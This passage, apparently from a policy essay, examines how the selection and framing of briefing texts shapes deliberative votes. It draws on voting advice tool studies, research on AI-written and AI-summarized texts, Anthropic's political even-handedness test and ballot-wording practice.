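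Officials who write titles also control when campaigners can start. Missouri once barred campaigners from collecting signatures for a referendum on a new law until the state had certified a title, and officials could take up to 51 of the campaigners' 90 days to prepare the wording. The state's supreme court struck down the rule in 2022, in a case brought by opponents of an abortion law who had given up their petition for lack of time. A city that allows several rounds of review for its briefing should set deadlines, or one side may be able to win by delaying.

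### Voting advice tools

In many European countries, voters can use a website that asks whether they agree with some 30 political statements and then tells them which party is closest to their views. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) measured how much the choice of statements matters, using material from a tool that the Flemish public broadcaster offered before Belgium's 2007 election.

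Political scientists from four universities wrote a shortlist of 50 statements, such as "Gay couples should be allowed to adopt children". They tried to balance the issues and the direction of the wording, and the parties accepted the list. A sample of 1,000 Flemish people responded to all 50 statements. Walgrave and his co-authors then simulated 500,000 versions of the tool, each with 36 statements drawn at random from the 50, and recorded which party each version recommended to each person.

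The share of people advised to vote for the largest alliance, the Christian democrats, ranged from 5% to 32% depending on the set of statements. The liberals' share ranged from 0.3% to 23%. These are the extremes of half a million draws. In most draws, the Christian democrats' share fell between about 8% and 24%. Any two sets shared at least 22 statements, so tools built from entirely different lists could disagree more.

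The table compares the average advice over all the simulated versions with the parties' shares of the vote in 2007.

| Party or alliance | Vote in 2007 | Average share of advice | Standard deviation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian democrats (CD&V-N-VA) | 29.6% | 16.0% | 4.1 points |
| Far right (Vlaams Belang) | 19.0% | 12.5% | 3.6 points |
| Liberals (VLD-Vivant) | 18.8% | 6.8% | 3.9 points |
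| Socialists (SP.A-Spirit) | 16.3% | 39.2% | 7.2 points |
| Greens (Groen!) | 6.3% | 3.8% | 2.5 points |

If the broadcaster had tried to make the tool fairer by drawing a separate random set of 36 statements for each user, the variation between versions would have averaged out, and the totals would have been close to the third column. The tool would have advised nearly 40% of users to vote for the socialists, who won 16% of the vote. Random selection keeps one unlucky set from affecting every user, but the shortlist from which the sets are drawn still determines the average.

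The gap between advice and votes does not prove that the shortlist was biased. Walgrave and colleagues point out that people also choose parties for reasons other than their positions on issues. Any judgment of a pool also requires a benchmark, and *A perfect match?* (2014) got a more favorable result with a different one. It compared the output of the same Belgian tool with a model that assigns voters to the nearest party on a left-right scale, and found the two similar.

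When the researchers left out the tool's issue weights, the 36 statements the broadcaster used gave every party a share close to its average over the random sets. So the last round of selection, which the public could see, shaped the advice much less than the drafting of the 50 statements did. Similarly, residents who watched a clerk draw between text A and text B would be watching the least important step.

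The parties can help draft the framings. Some tools let them veto statements or negotiate the wording, which protects each party from an unfair description of its position. A veto also lets a party remove a question on which its position is unpopular. If all the parties would rather avoid a subject, nobody drafting the statements has a reason to keep it.

### Pools written by an AI system

An AI system can write a hundred briefings as easily as two, so a city could try to get around the problem of selection by using a very large pool. Whether this works depends on how different the briefings are.

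*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 language models answer each of a set of open-ended requests 50 times, then counted how many models had produced the 50 most similar answers to each request. All 50 would come from one model if each model had its own distinctive style and ideas, and from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable. They came from about 8 models on average, and from more than 10 for some requests. Different models sometimes used identical phrases, and they often expressed the same main ideas in different words. Rewording the request did not prevent the overlap.

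Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because any two answers to the same question have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the original study's comparison was too weak because its baseline was answers to unrelated requests. They conclude that much of the homogeneity it reported comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the instructions reliably made a model's answers more varied, which is useful to a city that wants a varied pool.

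But a varied pool can still be slanted. Suppose the housing system writes text A and 20 paraphrases of it. The paraphrases keep the same facts, so if text A leaves out the system's record of mistakes, all 20 will too. Suppose that the omission and the choice of facts push readers 4 points towards Yes, and that the wording of each paraphrase adds a random push of about 3 points in either direction. Averaging over the 20 reduces the random part to about 0.7 points but leaves the 4 points unchanged.

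To get opposed texts, the city would have to ask for them, for example by telling the system to write first as a claimant who was wrongly refused and then as one who waited nine weeks. Whoever writes those instructions decides which points of view the texts represent. Asking several companies' models the same question would help less, because different models moved people's opinions in similar ways in the experiments with chatbots.

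The system's choice of facts also depends on what it reads. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarizing 3,000 opinions that members of the public had written on deliberation issues. It found two systematic biases. The summaries depended on the order of the opinions and tended to under-represent minority views.

Random assignment would help with only one of these. If the city shuffles the residents' letters before the system writes each version of the briefing, every letter has the same chance of a favorable place, and no resident gains from having written early. But if five letters in a hundred describe a wrongful refusal, and the system tends to leave out anything so rare, most versions will omit them however often the city shuffles. A better check would be to ask the people who wrote the letters whether each summary represents them.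 The same study trained a small model on thousands of human ratings to make these judgments automatically. That costs less than asking people, but it makes the outcome depend on a second AI system.

### Ways to govern the pool

**Rival sides write their own texts.** The tenants' association writes text B, and the housing department writes text A with or without the AI system's help. Each side has a reason to mention what the other leaves out, provided that both can see the same records, as the theory of competing persuaders requires. The city still decides who counts as a side and how many texts each side gets. If supporters submit six texts and opponents two, and the clerk draws from all eight with equal chances, about three quarters of the members will read a text in favor. The clerk can give the sides equal chances by drawing the side first and then one of that side's texts. The main drawback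 is that a side with more skill or money may write a much more persuasive text.

**Participants write the texts.** The city could ask residents to describe the proposal in their own words before they see any official briefing, and then draw from what they write. Neither the system nor the department would then do the drafting. But residents who have heard of the proposal only from a press release may repeat its phrases, and few of them will know the error rate. If hundreds respond, someone must choose among the texts or merge them. Merging them with an AI system would bring back the bias against rare views. Drawing from the unedited texts avoids that, though some members would receive a poor briefing. A separate group of residents should do the writing, so that members do not arrive with their own text to defend.

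**A neutral body tests the texts in pairs.** The AI company Anthropic does something like this with its own models. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides. eWeek's article *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that it weakens healthcare. A model does badly if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test also measures whether the model acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer.

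A city could use the same method to screen a system before letting it write both texts. The method is quick because another AI model does the grading, but the result depends on the grader's judgment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts that Claude models had already graded. The two disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic conceded that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

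The test also compares texts only with each other. To find out how much each one influences readers, the neutral body has to try it on people. In Pennsylvania, Republican officials complained that the state had written biased wording for ballot questions about emergency powers. Berwood Yost's *Ballot Initiative Experiment* describes how his polling center randomly gave survey respondents either the state's wording for one of the questions or the center's own plainer version.

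For the housing vote, a trial that includes a third group with no briefing and can detect differences of 5 points would need about 4,800 people, all to prepare for a vote by 100 people. A city could justify a trial that large for a decision it expects to keep for years, or share the trial with other cities considering the same system. The testers would still choose the comparison text and decide how large a difference is acceptable.

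**The city publishes the pool and the draw.** Anyone can then see which texts exist, what chance each had of being drawn, and who received which. Publication also prevents the system from steering the vote by making the pool's contents depend on facts that members can't see. It costs little money, but it weakens the experiment, because members can look up the texts they did not receive. Doing so improves their own judgment, but few may bother. In a smaller follow-up to Burnett's study, only 6% of participants clicked on a link to the measure's full text, placed just below its summary.

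Publishing the texts helps mainly because interested groups can check them on everybody's behalf, so it must happen early enough for them to object. The South Dakota Attorney General's *Draft Ballot Explanations* are one example. The attorney general must write an objective explanation of each measure in no more than 200 words, and the public can comment on the draft, but he decides which comments to accept. Someone also has to check that the final document contains the agreed wording, as Fresno's mistake in 2010 showed.

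**The city reports results by arm.** Readers of the report can see whether a majority held under every text or only in the combined total. This adds almost no work if the clerk records who received which text and keeps the ballots secret. The main drawback is political, since the losing side will point to whichever arm it won. In an assembly of 100, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 10 points between two arms about one time in three, so some of those complaints would be about random variation. Whoever decides what happens when the arms disagree still has discretion, so the city should set that rule before the vote, while nobody knows whom it will favor.

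These arrangements work better together. For example, rival authors may be badly matched, which testing on people would show in advance.

### When the list of sides is itself a framing

All these arrangements start from a list of sides, and someone can object that the list is already a framing. In the housing case, text A argues for faster payment and text B for human review. Both assume the system should keep assessing claims. A resident who thinks the city should hire more officials, or stop using the system altogether, can't find her view in either text. Even if the clerk assigns the texts fairly, all 100 members will spend the weekend weighing speed against human review. The designer has ruled out the other options before anyone draws lots, perhaps without noticing.

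The British referendum had the same difficulty. The final question treated Remain and Leave evenly, but Leave covered many possible arrangements, from close ties with the EU's market to none. Walgrave and colleagues point out that the number of possible statements is infinite, so anyone building a tool has to choose among them. Adding more sides doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide when to stop. It also makes each arm of the assembly smaller, with only ten people per arm if there are ten texts.

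The best reply is that people can contest a list they can see. In 2015 the Electoral Commission found that voters understood the government's question, but it still recommended a change, largely because campaigners told it that the question seemed biased. It said that their views added something its earlier research had lacked. Campaigners could name a specific fault without a test that first defined neutrality, and an accountable body had to respond in public. People can challenge a slant that the housing system picked up from press releases only if the city publishes the texts and the instructions that produced them.

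This reply works only for people who are able to object. Campaigners in a national referendum have staff and lawyers, while someone waiting for housing benefit may learn about the vote after it has happened. The city could pay for an advocate to speak for claimants, or let any group of 50 residents add a text to the pool. It could also ask the assembly whether a side is missing before anyone reads a briefing, and delay the vote if enough members say yes. The city would still have to decide how many residents or members are enough.
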